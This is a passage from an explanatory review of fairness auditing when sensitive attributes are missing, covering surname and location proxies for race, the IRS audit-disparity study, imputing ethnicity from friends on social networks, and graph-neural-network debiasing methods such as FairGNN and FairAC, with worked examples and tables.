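In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) obtained a much narrower range by adding assumptions and checking them. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated it for about 148 million tax returns from 2014, using a version of BISG that also uses first names. They then made two estimates of the difference in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers.

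The first is the weighted estimate. The second, the linear estimate, fits a straight line relating people's estimated probability of being Black to their chance of an audit. The estimated gap is the difference between the line's values at probabilities of 0% and 100%.

In the two-district example, the true advertising gap of 15 points lies between the two estimates. The weighted estimate is only 5 points. The share of viewers falls from 40% in the north to 28% in the south, while group A's share of residents falls from 80% to 40%. The linear estimate extends the line through these two points to a district of only A members and one of only B members, which gives a gap of 30 points.

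This works only under certain conditions. For the tax data, there were two:

- The IRS must audit Black taxpayers more often than other taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black. The weighted estimate is then too low.
- Among taxpayers of the same race, the IRS must more often audit those with a higher estimated probability of being Black. The linear estimate is then too high.

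If both tendencies are reversed, the estimates swap places but the true value still lies between them. If only one is reversed, the true value may lie outside that range. Elzayn and colleagues found that both conditions held in about 2.5 million tax records that they matched to North Carolina's voter register, which contains self-reported race.

They concluded that the audit rate for Black taxpayers was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points higher than for others. Because the IRS audited 0.54% of all taxpayers, this difference would mean that it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The bounds of Kallus, Mao and Zhou could not establish which group the IRS audited more often.

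The researchers could also investigate the cause of the gap, much of which arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers with low and middle incomes. In simulations, choosing audits to find the most unpaid tax of any kind would have led to fewer audits of Black claimants than of others. The gap was largely due to a policy of looking for wrongly claimed credits. A fairness audit that uses proxies can therefore uncover a serious disparity and help explain it, even when the institution has never recorded race.

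*Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to other measures, including the equal opportunity gap. In tests on voter data, its ranges were up to 5.5 times narrower than those from earlier methods. Checking the method's conditions requires the real attribute for a small part of the data. On a social network, the people who provide it would often be volunteers. If disclosure is related to the outcome, as in the earlier example of users who fill in their profiles when looking for work, the conditions could hold among the volunteers but fail among everyone else.

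### Fair to the proxy, unfair to the group

*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* shows that fairness to proxy groups does not guarantee fairness to the real groups. Suppose a lender has 200 applicants, and an auditor sorts them by surname into two sets of 100. The lender approves 50 people in each set, so the gap in approval rates between the sets is zero.

| | Approved members of A | Approved members of B |
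|---|---|---|
| First set of surnames | 50 of 80 | 0 of 20 |
| Second set of surnames | 20 of 20 | 30 of 80 |
| Total | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

The true gap is 40 points. The opposite error, finding a gap where none exists, is also possible. If the lender approved 45 members of A and 15 of B in the first surname set, and 5 of A and 35 of B in the second, the sets would have approval rates of 60% and 40%, even though half of each real group would get a loan.

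The surnames in this example are a fairly good proxy, since they put 80% of people in the right group. But the proxy's errors are related to the lender's decisions. In the first table, all 20 members of A with surnames typical of B got a loan, while only 50 of the other 80 members did.

### When a weak proxy is enough

If the errors are unrelated to the outcome, even a weak proxy can work. This requires that members of A have the same approval rate whichever set their surname falls into, and likewise for B. Then

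gap between proxy groups = true gap × (A's share of the first set − A's share of the second set)

With shares of 80% and 20%, the proxy shows 60% of the true gap. A true gap of 15 points appears as 9, and the auditor can divide by 0.6 to correct it. If the proxy gap is zero, so is the true one. Under this assumption, a proxy with shares of 55% and 45% would also work, but the auditor would have to multiply the measured gap by ten, which would also multiply any sampling error by ten.

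The auditor needs to know the two shares and trust the assumption. In the example of the two districts, this correction is the same as the linear estimate, 12 points divided by 0.4, which gives 30 points. The result is twice the true gap because the assumption fails. Among group B's members, 40% of those in the north saw the advertisement, but only 20% of those in the south did.

Another solution is to build the proxy for one particular audit. The weighted estimate is exact if the estimated probabilities add up to the right number of members of each group, both among people who received the favourable result and among those who did not. Of the 340 users who saw the job advertisement, 240 belong to A, as do 360 of the 660 who did not see it. An auditor could give every viewer a 71% probability of belonging to A and everybody else 55%. These probabilities are nearly useless for guessing which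 group an individual belongs to, but they produce exactly the right gap of 15 points.

To get the two percentages, the auditor would need a random sample of viewers and non-viewers whose group is known. A proxy adjusted in this way for one advertisement may also be wrong for the next. Proxies based on a user's friends have the same limits, and their errors depend on who befriends whom.

In some audits, the supposed proxy may be the characteristic that matters most. Wang and colleagues mention software that detects abusive comments, for which the writer's dialect may be more relevant than their race. They also cite a facial analysis audit that classified people by skin type because racial categories vary between places and over time. A social network could check whether its moderation software removes more posts in one dialect without estimating any user's ethnicity. This would reveal a fault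 in the software, but a court considering ethnic discrimination would probably still want to know how the fault affected ethnic groups.

### Surnames in European countries

BISG needs one table that links surnames to ethnicity and another that links places to ethnicity. The US census supplies both, with figures for neighbourhoods of 600 to 3,000 people. Many European countries have neither table. The French and German censuses do not record ethnicity. England and Wales publish census figures on ethnicity, and *Beyond Internal Data* suggests using British census data for audits of this kind.

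Auditors in Europe cannot use the American surname table unchanged. The name Silva suggests Hispanic origin in the United States, but it is one of the most common surnames among the majority population of Portugal. The American categories also fit poorly. A platform in Germany might want to know whether it disadvantages users of Turkish or Kurdish origin, groups that the US census doesn't count as separate races.

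Some countries have statistics on where residents or their parents were born, which an auditor could use to sort surnames by country of origin. But country of origin is not the same as ethnicity. Many Kurdish families from Turkey have Turkish surnames, and many Black Dutch people with roots in Suriname have Dutch ones. Roma families who have lived in a country for generations do not stand out in statistics on country of birth. A surname method would count many of these people as members of the majority or of another minority. If those counted as majority face discrimination because of their appearance or where they live, their results would make the majority's look worse and hide part of the gap.

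The lack of data also makes it hard to detect such errors. The American researchers could check their estimates against mortgage records and North Carolina's voter register, both of which contain self-reported race. Without such records, auditors can't tell whether a 27% estimate is right 27% of the time. They also can't use the bounds of Kallus, Mao and Zhou, which need a dataset linking the proxy to the real attribute.

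Names work better for gender and age. The French statistics office, for example, publishes the number of babies given each first name by sex and year of birth. An auditor in a country without such statistics for ethnicity would probably have to survey a random sample of users. If enough people respond and they are representative, the auditor could estimate the gap directly from their answers. Surnames could then make the estimate more precise by adding information about users outside the sample, but the auditor would still have to collect special category data first.

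## When does filling in attributes from friends reproduce bias?

Where no census links surnames to ethnicity, a platform can guess a user's ethnicity from friends who disclose theirs. These guesses can be right for nine users in ten yet wrong for a third of minority users, because many minority users have mostly majority friends. If a user's friends have no bearing on the audited result, the wrong labels make the gap between the groups look smaller than it is. But the gap can look larger than it is if minority users with mostly minority friends get much worse results than other minority users. An auditor who knows only the guessed labels cannot tell whether they shrink or exaggerate the gap.

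### Letting friends vote

The simplest method is a majority vote, which assigns each user with a missing attribute to the group most of their friends belong to. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of a network, and its members make up 60% of minority users' friends and 10% of majority users' friends. If people made friends at random, both figures would be 20%, so homophily is strong.

An auditor wants to label 1,000 users who left the ethnicity field blank, and looks at three friends of each who filled it in. The vote labels a minority user correctly if at least two of the three belong to the minority. If the friends' groups are independent of each other, the probability is

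3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 64.8%

For a majority user, the probability of a wrong label is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

| | Labelled minority | Labelled majority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority users | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| Majority users | 22 | 778 | 800 |
| Total | 152 | 848 | 1,000 |

About 91% of the labels are correct, but the vote mislabels 35% of minority users and only 3% of majority users. As a result, the minority appears to make up 15% of users instead of 20%. The overall accuracy is only a modest gain over the 80% an auditor would get by labelling everyone as majority.

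A majority vote among friends works for minority users only if most of their friends are also in the minority. If 40% of their friends were, twice the share expected if friendships were random, the vote would still mislabel 65% of these users. Asking more friends would increase the error, to 75% with 11 friends.

The vote also depends on which friends disclose their group. Suppose 60% of a minority user's friends belong to the minority, but majority users are twice as likely to disclose. Then only 43% of the friends who disclose belong to the minority, and the vote mislabels 61% of minority users. Minority users who withhold their group therefore make the labels of other minority users less accurate.

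Error rates can also differ between groups of equal size. Saxena and colleagues cite Instagram data in which men showed much stronger homophily than women. If 70% of men's contacts were men and 55% of women's contacts were women, assigning each person the majority gender among three randomly chosen contacts would mislabel 22% of men and 43% of women.

### How wrong labels change the measured gap

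Suppose 40% of majority users and 25% of minority users saw a job advertisement, a gap of 15 points. Assume for now that wrong labels are unrelated to the outcome within each group, so that mislabelled minority users also saw the advertisement 25% of the time. Among the 152 users labelled as minority, 85% really belong to the minority. Among the 848 labelled as majority, 8% do. The rates that the auditor sees are mixtures:

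- Labelled minority: 0.853 × 25% + 0.147 × 40% = 27.2%
- Labelled majority: 0.083 × 25% + 0.917 × 40% = 38.8%

The measured gap is 11.5 points. It equals the true gap times the difference between the minority's shares of the two labelled sets, here 0.853 − 0.083 = 0.77, as with surname proxies whose errors are unrelated to the outcome. An auditor could correct for this factor only with a sample of users whose real group is known. Adding 1,000 truthful answers from a similar set of users to the 1,000 guesses would raise the measured gap to 13.4 points, because a smaller share of the labels would be wrong.

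Users with few friends do more damage to the measurement than users with many.

| Friends who vote | Minority users mislabelled | Majority users mislabelled | Measured gap (true gap: 15 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 7.5 points |
| 3 | 35% | 3% | 11.5 points |
| 11 | 25% | Under 0.1% | 14.1 points |

The last row is optimistic because it assumes that every minority user draws friends from the same mixture. But some have almost only majority friends, and asking a larger number of those friends will not correct the user's label.

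A rule that misses fewer minority users can make the audit less accurate. If an auditor labelled users as minority whenever at least one of three friends was, the rule would find 94% of minority users but also mislabel 27% of majority users. Most people labelled as minority would then belong to the majority, and the measured gap would fall to 6.6 points.

Weighting users by their probability of belonging to the minority does not solve the problem either. With these figures, that probability is 23% for a user with one minority friend out of three. The weighted estimate gives the correct size for the minority but a gap of only 8 points, because group membership makes a difference of 15 points even among users with the same mix of friends.

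### When friends influence the result

The assumption that wrong labels are unrelated to the outcome is doubtful on a social network. A majority vote over friends' attributes correctly labels minority users whose friends are mostly in the minority but mislabels those whose friends are mostly in the majority, and the platform may treat these two groups differently.

Suppose minority users whom the vote labels correctly saw the advertisement 18% of the time, and those it mislabels saw it 38% of the time. The overall rate is still 25% for the minority and 40% for the majority. The auditor now measures a gap of 18.6 points, because the minority users counted as majority saw the advertisement nearly as often as the majority did. The table compares this with other patterns, all with a true gap of about 15 points.

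| Minority users labelled correctly who saw the advertisement | Mislabelled minority users who saw it | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 11.5 points |
| 18% | 38% | 18.6 points |
| 22% | 31% | 14.6 points |
| 30% | 16% | 6.5 points |

Mislabelling mixes the groups, which makes their measured rates more similar. But the minority users who are labelled correctly are those with the most minority friends, and the measured gap widens if they fare worse than the rest of the minority. In this example, the two effects roughly cancel out when mislabelled minority users see the advertisement 10 percentage points more often than correctly labelled ones. The auditor overstates the gap if this difference is larger and understates it if the difference is smaller or reversed.

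Whether the measured gap is too small or too large therefore depends on the cause of the unfairness. If recruiters reject people because of their names, a minority applicant's friends may make little difference, and the measured gap will probably be too small. It will be smaller still if the people who suffer most are minority users with few contacts in their own group. But if a graph neural network chooses the audience for the advertisement, it uses data from the same friends that the vote uses. Minority users surrounded by other minority users may then get the worst results, which would make the measured gap too large.

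Such a model could also disadvantage majority users with mostly minority friends. If they too saw the advertisement only 18% of the time, the measured gap would rise from 18.6 to 21.8 points, while the true gap would fall slightly, to 14.3. The auditor would find a real disadvantage for people with mostly minority friends but mistake part of it for a difference between the majority and minority groups.

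### Imputation by a graph neural network

A graph neural network can replace the vote. A developer trains it on the users who disclosed their group. The network predicts each user's group from the user's profile and data from friends, and training adjusts it so that its predictions match the users' answers more often. The developer then applies it to everyone else.

Unlike a vote among friends, a trained network can learn how much weight to give friends compared with other clues, such as the pages a user follows. It can also use the profiles of friends who have not disclosed their group, and it can learn from heterophily, the tendency to connect with people from other groups. On a dating site where most contacts are between men and women, a vote would get most users' gender wrong, but a trained network could learn that users' contacts are usually of the opposite gender.

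However, ordinary training maximizes overall accuracy. If the data suggest that each user in a group has a 40% chance of belonging to the minority, the most accurate guess for each is the majority, so the network will mislabel the 40% who belong to the minority. A developer can give errors about minority users more weight, but this mislabels more majority users, as the rule requiring one minority friend did.

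Looking further into the network does not reliably solve the problem. In the example, 60% of a minority user's friends belong to the minority, compared with 10% of a majority user's. Among friends of friends, the shares are 40% and 15%, and one step further they are 30% and 17.5%. Repeated averaging eventually gives everyone about 20%. *Propagate and Inject* (Um, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods that fill in missing data by spreading known values along ties have this weakness, producing nearly identical values of a given feature for everybody. If every user has the same estimated chance of belonging to the minority, the measured gap between the groups is zero, however the platform treats them.

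### The graphs used for testing

Most experiments in this field use the same six graphs, and only three of them contain social ties. Two come from Pokec, the Slovak social network, and one links basketball players through Twitter. In the other three, German, Credit and Bail, the "friends" are people with similar records.

*Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (2021) built those three graphs from ordinary tables of bank clients, credit card users and criminal defendants. It linked two people if their similarity was at least 80% of the maximum in German, 70% in Credit and 60% in Bail. A link therefore mostly repeats information already in the table. The graphs contain no data on friendships, so imputing a bank client's gender from these neighbours only shows whether people with similar accounts have the same gender.

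The graphs also differ greatly in homophily. *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Mao and colleagues, 2024) counts the ties between each combination of groups, which lets us compare the number of ties within groups with the number expected by chance. The last two columns compare the accuracy of a graph neural network that imputed the sensitive attribute, reported in *Fair Graph Machine Learning Under Adversarial Missingness Processes* (Lina and Silva, 2023), with the accuracy of putting everyone in the larger group.

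| Graph | Sensitive attribute | Ties within a group | Expected by chance | Imputation accuracy | Everyone in the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Gender | 80% | 57% | 70% | 69% |
| Credit | Age | 96% | 84% | 90% | 91% |
| Bail | Race | 52% | 50% | 56% | 51% |

The network's 90% accuracy on Credit was no better than that of a rule that ignores all the data. The comparison is approximate, because Lina and Silva hid the attributes of poorly connected people, who may not have the same mix of groups as the whole dataset. Still, accuracy alone is a poor measure of whether an imputation method can find the smaller group.

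*Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) argues that message passing can worsen unfairness because nodes in the commonly used graphs strongly tend to connect to others with the same sensitive attribute. That explanation fits the German and Credit graphs better than Bail, where ties are almost unrelated to race.

Pokec contains real friendships, but its sensitive attribute is region. About 95% of ties in the larger sample stay within a region, so friends' regions predict a user's own unusually well. Results for region may not carry over to ethnicity or religion, and they probably don't carry over to gender. Even here, Lina and Silva's imputation network predicted region correctly for only 81% of users when the poorly connected ones had no recorded region.

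Qian and colleagues also question how much the graphs can show about bias from ties. They compared a graph neural network with an ordinary neural network that ignored ties.

| Graph | Accuracy without ties | Accuracy with ties | Parity gap without ties | Parity gap with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.4% | 71.5% | 7.3 points | 36.7 points |
| Credit | 76.9% | 73.6% | 2.3 points | 11.5 points |
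| Bail | 88.1% | 84.5% | 0.8 points | 7.4 points |
| Pokec (larger sample) | 65.2% | 69.4% | 2.8 points | 4.8 points |
| Basketball | 67.3% | 72.0% | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |

In the three artificial graphs, using ties widened the gap without noticeably improving predictions, so a developer would have no reason to use them. In Pokec, ties improved accuracy, but the gap widened much less than in Dai and Wang's experiment, where it rose from 3.8 to 9.9 points. For the basketball players, the gap narrowed, whereas Dai and Wang had found a small increase.

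Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers choose when to stop training. Qian and colleagues chose the stage with the smallest fairness gaps among those with nearly the best accuracy. When they applied three other selection rules to one debiasing method on the German data, its parity gap ranged from 2.6 to 8.2 points. A difference of a few points between two papers may therefore be unrelated to friends or missing data.

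Qian and colleagues collected two graphs of who follows whom on Twitter. One contains 3,508 American basketball and baseball players, with race as the sensitive attribute, and about 83% of its ties are between people of the same race. The other contains 6,951 people in computer science or psychology, and about 62% of its ties are between people of the same gender. If ties formed by chance, both figures would be about 50%. If everyone's ties followed the observed averages, a majority vote among three contacts would correctly identify race for 92% of the athletes, but gender for only 68% of the second group.

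The athlete graph needs care as a test of fairness because the task is to predict a player's sport. About 92% of its white players play baseball, compared with 7% of its Black players, so even perfect predictions would have a parity gap of about 86 points.

### Imputation without friends

Mansoor, Ali and colleagues (2022), in *Impact Of Missing Data Imputation On The Fairness And Accuracy*, ran the broadest experiment on imputation and fairness in these graphs. They deleted values from the training data of all six graphs, imputed them and trained four kinds of classifier, two of them designed to be fair. In some runs only the sensitive attribute had missing values, and in others 10% or 40% of all attributes did. With all three missingness mechanisms and several rates, this made 32 scenarios, each run five times.

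The fairness gaps generally grew as more data went missing. The table shows the largest reported increases for runs where only the sensitive attribute had missing values and each person was equally likely to be missing it.

| Graph and measure | 10% missing | 70% missing |
|---|---|---|
| German, parity gap | 7.1 points | 18.9 points |
| German, equal opportunity gap | 2.3 points | 15.1 points |
| Credit, parity gap | 4.4 points | 8.8 points |
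| Credit, equal opportunity gap | 2.8 points | 5.8 points |

The increases on the other four graphs were smaller. Mansoor and colleagues attribute most of the fairness problems to unequal group sizes. They found that missing values in the larger group did more harm in German and Credit, where that group is much larger.

Mansoor and colleagues compared four ways to fill in the gaps. The first inserts the average of the known values, the second copies from people with similar records, and the other two use simple patterns in the whole table. They considered the differences between the methods "not that prominent" and published the main results only for the second. That judgement fits the graph neural network best. For another classifier, Node2Vec, the choice of method considerably affected the parity gap on the German data.

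These results do not show that homophily caused the wider gaps, because none of the four imputation methods uses ties. The "nearest neighbours" method looks for similar records, whether or not the people know each other. The classifiers did use ties, so homophily may have spread the effects of wrong values, but Mansoor and colleagues did not vary homophily or compare imputation with and without friends. The two graphs with the largest effects were also artificial. The experiment does show that imputation can go along with less fair predictions even when it ignores friends.

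Another problem with the real social networks is that many Pokec profiles were already incomplete, and Mansoor and colleagues removed these before deleting any values themselves. This cut one sample from about 67,800 users to 6,500 and the other from about 66,600 to 8,000. The roughly nine in ten users removed included everyone who had chosen to leave a relevant field blank. The remaining users also lost most of their friends from the graph. The results therefore describe artificial gaps in the profiles of people who disclose a lot, and users who withhold information may differ from them.

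Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) also warn in *FairGE* that generating missing sensitive attributes may add bias. In their test on the Credit graph, the parity gap of one debiasing method that relies on imputation rose from about 0.8 points with complete data to 1.6 with a tenth of the attributes missing. An increase of less than one point on an artificial graph is weak evidence about social networks, and the gaps did not grow steadily as more attributes went missing.

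### Averaging can create a difference

*On the Discrimination Risk of Mean Aggregation Feature Imputation in Graphs* (Subramonian, Chang and Sun, 2022) provides more direct evidence about ties. It studies the reverse case, in which everyone's group is known but other information, such as work experience, is missing. This matters because an auditor measuring the equal opportunity gap needs to know who is qualified.

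In one example, six job applicants, three disabled and three not, all have five years' experience, but only the non-disabled applicants' experience is on record. The disabled applicants are tied to one another, but only one is tied to a non-disabled applicant. A common method that spreads known values along ties assigns that disabled applicant five years' experience and the other two 4.33 years. The method adjusts for the number of ties, so applicants with fewer ties get lower values. A hiring model trained on the completed data could learn to reject disabled applicants for lack of experience, even though the two groups are equally experienced.

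Subramonian and colleagues proved limits on the difference between groups after repeated averaging. Each averaging step multiplies these limits by a factor that depends on how many ties cross between the groups. If the groups are equally large and half of each group's values are missing, the factor is one minus the share of ties that cross. It is 0.5 when 50% of ties cross and 0.95 when 5% do, so a difference can persist much longer in the second case. In artificial networks with two groups, the measured differences generally followed this pattern.

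Imputing attributes from friends can therefore distort an audit in two ways at once. Imputing ethnicity may put people in the wrong group and hide a gap, while also imputing qualifications may make the groups look more different than they are. If the minority appears less qualified, showing its members fewer job advertisements will seem justified, and the equal opportunity gap will look smaller than it is.

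The evidence from real data is weaker. Subramonian and colleagues changed the averaging method to limit differences between groups. This worked in artificial networks but did not make predictions fairer on the German and Credit graphs. Those graphs link people with similar financial records, so the result doesn't settle what would happen with real friendships.

### Hiding the attributes of poorly connected users

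Lina and Silva examined what happens when the sensitive attribute is missing and its absence follows a pattern in the network. The 2026 version of their paper begins with an invented example of credit decisions in a small network where some people's gender is unknown. Among people whose gender is known, the parity gap is 25 percentage points. If each of the others is assigned the gender of most of their neighbours, the gap falls to 9 points. If they are assigned the genders that make the decisions look as unfair as possible, it rises to 47 points.

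The vote produced the most favourable result because it ignored who had received credit. The true gap in such a case could be anywhere from 9 to 47 points. An auditor who reports only the result after imputation hides this uncertainty. Including the worst case would show readers how much the conclusion depends on the guesses.

Lina and Silva then tested three ways of hiding the sensitive attribute in the six usual graphs. The first hid it at random. The second started with people who fit the general pattern, meaning members of the better-off group with a good outcome and members of the worse-off group with a bad one. The third hid it for people with the fewest ties. They used a graph neural network to impute the missing values, then measured how strongly the completed attribute correlated with the outcome in the data, such as good or bad credit.

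When fewer than half of the attributes were known, hiding those of poorly connected people consistently made the correlation look weaker than it was. The other two patterns did somewhat less harm. The largest discrepancy was 433%, in the basketball graph with 20% of attributes known. That estimate was very far from the real correlation, though the graph had only 403 players. The 433% can't be the share of the bias that the imputation missed, since missing all of it would produce an error of only 100%.

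The voting example helps explain the result, because a true gap of 15 points appears as 7.5 with one friend and 14.1 with eleven. If the missing attributes belong mainly to people with few friends, imputation is used mostly where it is least reliable. The network also learns from well-connected people, whose friendships may follow different patterns.

Lina and Silva measured bias in the recorded outcomes rather than in an algorithm's decisions, so the errors in a platform audit could be larger or smaller than theirs. The direction of the error might also differ if users with few friends were treated unusually well or badly. Their remedy is to train the model against the worst plausible imputation.

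Such missingness is called adversarial because someone could produce it on purpose. A platform that wanted to look fair could withhold selected users' attributes from an auditor and blame a technical fault. This is harder to detect than falsified data because every value the auditor receives is correct. Lina and Silva proved that finding the most misleading selection is computationally hard even in a simplified version of the problem, but hiding the least connected users requires only a count of each user's ties. An auditor can make this manipulation harder by choosing the sample instead of letting the platform choose it, or by checking whether the people with missing attributes have unusually few ties.

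### When the network affects who discloses

The same pattern can arise without any intention to deceive. Serrano, Jeudy and colleagues (2026), in *Drop the mask! GAMM*, classify missing attributes by what their absence depends on. Their taxonomy extends the usual missingness mechanisms to networks:

- The user's own attributes: people with high salaries leave the salary field blank.
- The user's position: people with few contacts disclose less, or people with many contacts are more careful.
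- The attributes of the user's friends: someone hides their salary because their friends earn more or less.
- A combination of these.

Whether a user discloses a sensitive attribute can depend on their friends' attributes. A user might leave the religion field blank because most of their friends belong to a minority that faces harassment, even if the user does not belong to it. Whatever the absence depends on, the problem is milder if the auditor can see all of those factors and harder if some are hidden. If a user reacts to friends' religions that are themselves missing from the data, an auditor cannot correct for this by looking at what the friends disclosed.

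Serrano and colleagues tested six imputation methods on twelve graphs, with 20%, 50% or 80% of values missing. They first made missingness depend on people's own attributes, then on their neighbours' attributes. In 2,304 comparisons, this change made imputation significantly less accurate in 46.6%, significantly more accurate in 11.5%, and not significantly different in the rest. Accuracy fell in about 68% of comparisons when missingness depended on hidden values, compared with 19% when it depended only on visible data.

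In the milder form, the imputation methods performed about the same under both kinds of missingness on homophilic graphs, because neighbours resemble the person whose data are missing. On heterophilic graphs, most methods did significantly worse when missingness depended on the neighbours.

Homophily no longer gave reliable protection when missingness depended on neighbours' hidden values. The table shows how much average error grew for two methods with 20% of values missing. Feature Propagation spreads known values along ties, and GRIOT combines a graph neural network with a technique that keeps imputed values statistically similar to the known ones.

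| Graph | Type | Feature Propagation | GRIOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Homophilic | 69% | 17% |
| Cornell | Heterophilic | 46% | 77% |
| Tolokers | Heterophilic | 35% | No increase |

The strength of the effect seems to depend as much on the method as on the type of network. Serrano and colleagues conclude that the effect is strongest in heterophilic graphs. This is true of GRIOT on Cornell, which has only 183 nodes, but Feature Propagation lost more accuracy on Cora than on either heterophilic graph.

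Serrano and colleagues also measured errors in reconstructed features, which do not directly measure fairness, and several of their graphs consist of scientific papers or web pages rather than people. They classified the graphs by whether neighbours have the same label, meaning the category a model is supposed to predict. *Fairness in Augmented Graph Learning* (2025) distinguishes this from homophily by sensitive attribute. A professional network could have strong homophily by occupation but little by religion, and the homophily by occupation would not help an auditor impute religion.

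An auditor can't tell from the data alone whether users stay silent because of their own religion or their friends', especially if the two usually coincide. But the auditor can test how sensitive the result is by taking users whose group is known, hiding it for those with few ties or many minority friends, imputing it, and comparing the measured gap with the real one. If the real gap is 15 points but the test results are 8 and 19, the imputed figure for everyone else deserves little trust. If the gap barely changes, that is reassuring about the patterns tested, though only for the kind of people who disclose their group.

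## Can a model be debiased by estimating the missing attributes?

A platform can estimate the sensitive attribute of users who withhold it, then train its model to treat the estimated groups alike. On the usual test graphs, this has in most cases narrowed the gap between the real groups, sometimes by more than four-fifths, even though the estimates put many people in the wrong group. The method comes with no practical guarantee, and in one test the gap was no smaller afterwards. A more cautious version trains the model against the least favourable plausible labels. It scored two to four points lower on a common measure of accuracy than a model that ignores fairness.

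### FairGNN

Dai and Wang introduced the approach in a method called FairGNN, published in 2021. It combines three models.

- The estimator is a graph neural network that learns from users who disclosed their group and predicts the group of everyone else.
- The classifier is a second graph neural network, which makes the prediction the platform actually wants, such as a user's field of work.
- The adversary examines the classifier's internal representation of each user and tries to work out the user's disclosed or estimated group.

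The classifier and the adversary train together. The adversary learns to recognise the groups from the classifier's representations, and the classifier changes those representations to make the groups harder to recognise. If a well-trained adversary cannot tell the groups apart, the representations contain no usable information about group membership, so predictions based on them cannot favour either group.

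A covariance penalty also acts on the predictions directly:

L_R = |Cov(ŝ, ŷ)| = |E[(ŝ − E[ŝ])(ŷ − E[ŷ])]|

Here ŝ is the disclosed or estimated group and ŷ is the prediction. If both are 0 or 1, the penalty equals the statistical parity gap multiplied by each group's share of the population. In the example with 600 users in group A, 400 in group B and a 15-point gap, the penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.036.

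During training, however, ŷ is a score between 0 and 1, and groups with equal average scores can still get favourable results at different rates. Suppose everyone in A scores 0.6, while 60% of B score 1 and the rest score 0. The penalty is zero, but with a cut-off of 0.5, all of A and only 60% of B get the favourable result. The adversary may detect such differences because its input is the whole representation.

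The combined objective is

min (classifier, estimator) max (adversary): L_C + L_E + αL_R − βL_A

L_C is the classifier's error on its main task, L_E is the estimator's error on users who disclosed their group, and L_A is the adversary's error. Because of the minus sign, the classifier is trained to increase the adversary's error, while the adversary is trained to reduce it. The developer sets α and β, and higher values put more weight on fairness.

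After training, the platform needs only the classifier and can delete the estimator and all the labels.

In Dai and Wang's experiments, FairGNN reduced bias while keeping accuracy high, and it became a standard comparison for later methods. Lina and Silva tested it under harder conditions, with the attribute known for only 30% of people and hidden for those with the fewest ties. On Pokec-n, the smaller of the two Pokec samples, FairGNN still reduced the parity gap between regions from 11.1 to 2.1 points and the equal opportunity gap from 10.5 to 3.1. In their survey, Wang and colleagues consider the approach unsuitable when too many attributes are missing, because the estimator has too little to learn from.

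### Users with an empty profile

FairGNN assumes that users withhold only the sensitive attribute, but some users have no profile data at all, for example because they have just joined. Guo, Chu and Li (2023) argue in *Fair Attribute Completion on Graph with Missing Attributes* that FairGNN cannot estimate the group of such users. This claim seems too strong, since a graph neural network can still use their friends' data, but the estimate would then depend entirely on those friends.

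Their own method, FairAC, fills in a summary of the missing profile without assigning the user to a group.

1. It describes each user's position in the network by a list of numbers, using only the ties.
2. It compresses each available profile into a shorter list of numbers. Training favours summaries from which the model can reconstruct the profile but an adversary cannot identify the sensitive attribute.
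3. It temporarily hides some of these profiles, in the same proportion as profiles are really missing, and estimates each hidden summary as a weighted average of the friends' summaries.
4. It adjusts the weights until the estimates are close to the real summaries but do not help the adversary. It then uses the weights to fill in the empty profiles.

Each friend's weight depends on the network positions of both the user and the friend. Suppose a user has two friends, whom the model scores 1 and 0. It divides e^score for each friend by the sum of the two e^score values, which gives weights of 73% and 27%. If a number in the summary is 0.8 for the first friend and 0.4 for the second, the estimate is 0.69, compared with a plain average of 0.6.

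FairAC needs the sensitive attribute of users who have profiles, because its adversary learns from them, so it does not solve the problem of users who fill in everything except their religion. Its summaries of a user's friends can also mislead when those friends are unlike the user, as with the disabled applicants described by Subramonian and colleagues, who appeared to have too little work experience.

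### Newer methods that use an estimator

EU users can ask a platform to erase their data, but retraining a model after every request takes a lot of computation. *FairGU* (Luo, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines FairGNN's three models and covariance penalty with a way to remove deleted users' influence from a trained model. It compares how important each parameter is for the deleted users and for all users, then shrinks those that matter mainly for the deleted users. At a strength setting of 1, a parameter four times as important for the deleted users as for all users shrinks to a quarter of its value.

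After FairGU removed 5% of users from Pokec-n, the parity gap was 0.7 points. It was 3.9 points in a variant that did not train the estimator in advance, which made its labels less accurate, and 5.2 points without the fairness training. On the larger Pokec sample, Pokec-z, training the estimator in advance made less difference. The gap was 1.1 points with it and 2.1 without, and results varied by more than a point between runs. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that estimating attributes raises privacy concerns because it can reconstruct what users did not want to reveal, but FairGU's own estimator does this too.

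*Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents FairGLite, a method meant to limit the damage from uncertain estimates. It trains an estimator of the missing attribute, freezes it, and then gives people with more confident estimates more weight in the fairness penalty. Someone whose attribute is estimated with 95% confidence counts about 1.7 times as much as someone in the same group estimated with 55% confidence.

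This does not protect against confident mistakes. In the earlier example of a vote among three friends, 60% of minority users' friends belonged to the minority. About 6% of minority users would therefore have three majority friends, and a well-calibrated estimator would assign these users a 98% probability of belonging to the majority.

The table shows parity gaps in points, with accuracy in brackets, when 40% of the attributes in the training data were missing at random.

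| Graph | No debiasing | FairGNN | FairAC | FairGLite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 11.7 (78.1%) | 12.3 (68.7%) | 4.7 (74.8%) | 3.5 (74.3%) |
| Pokec-z | 7.5 (69.9%) | 3.8 (68.9%) | 3.2 (65.5%) | 3.1 (67.1%) |
| Pokec-n | 8.4 (68.9%) | 3.6 (67.5%) | 2.6 (67.5%) | 2.3 (68.9%) |
| Basketball | 6.3 (66.8%) | 3.6 (65.8%) | 3.5 (67.3%) | 3.2 (72.3%) |

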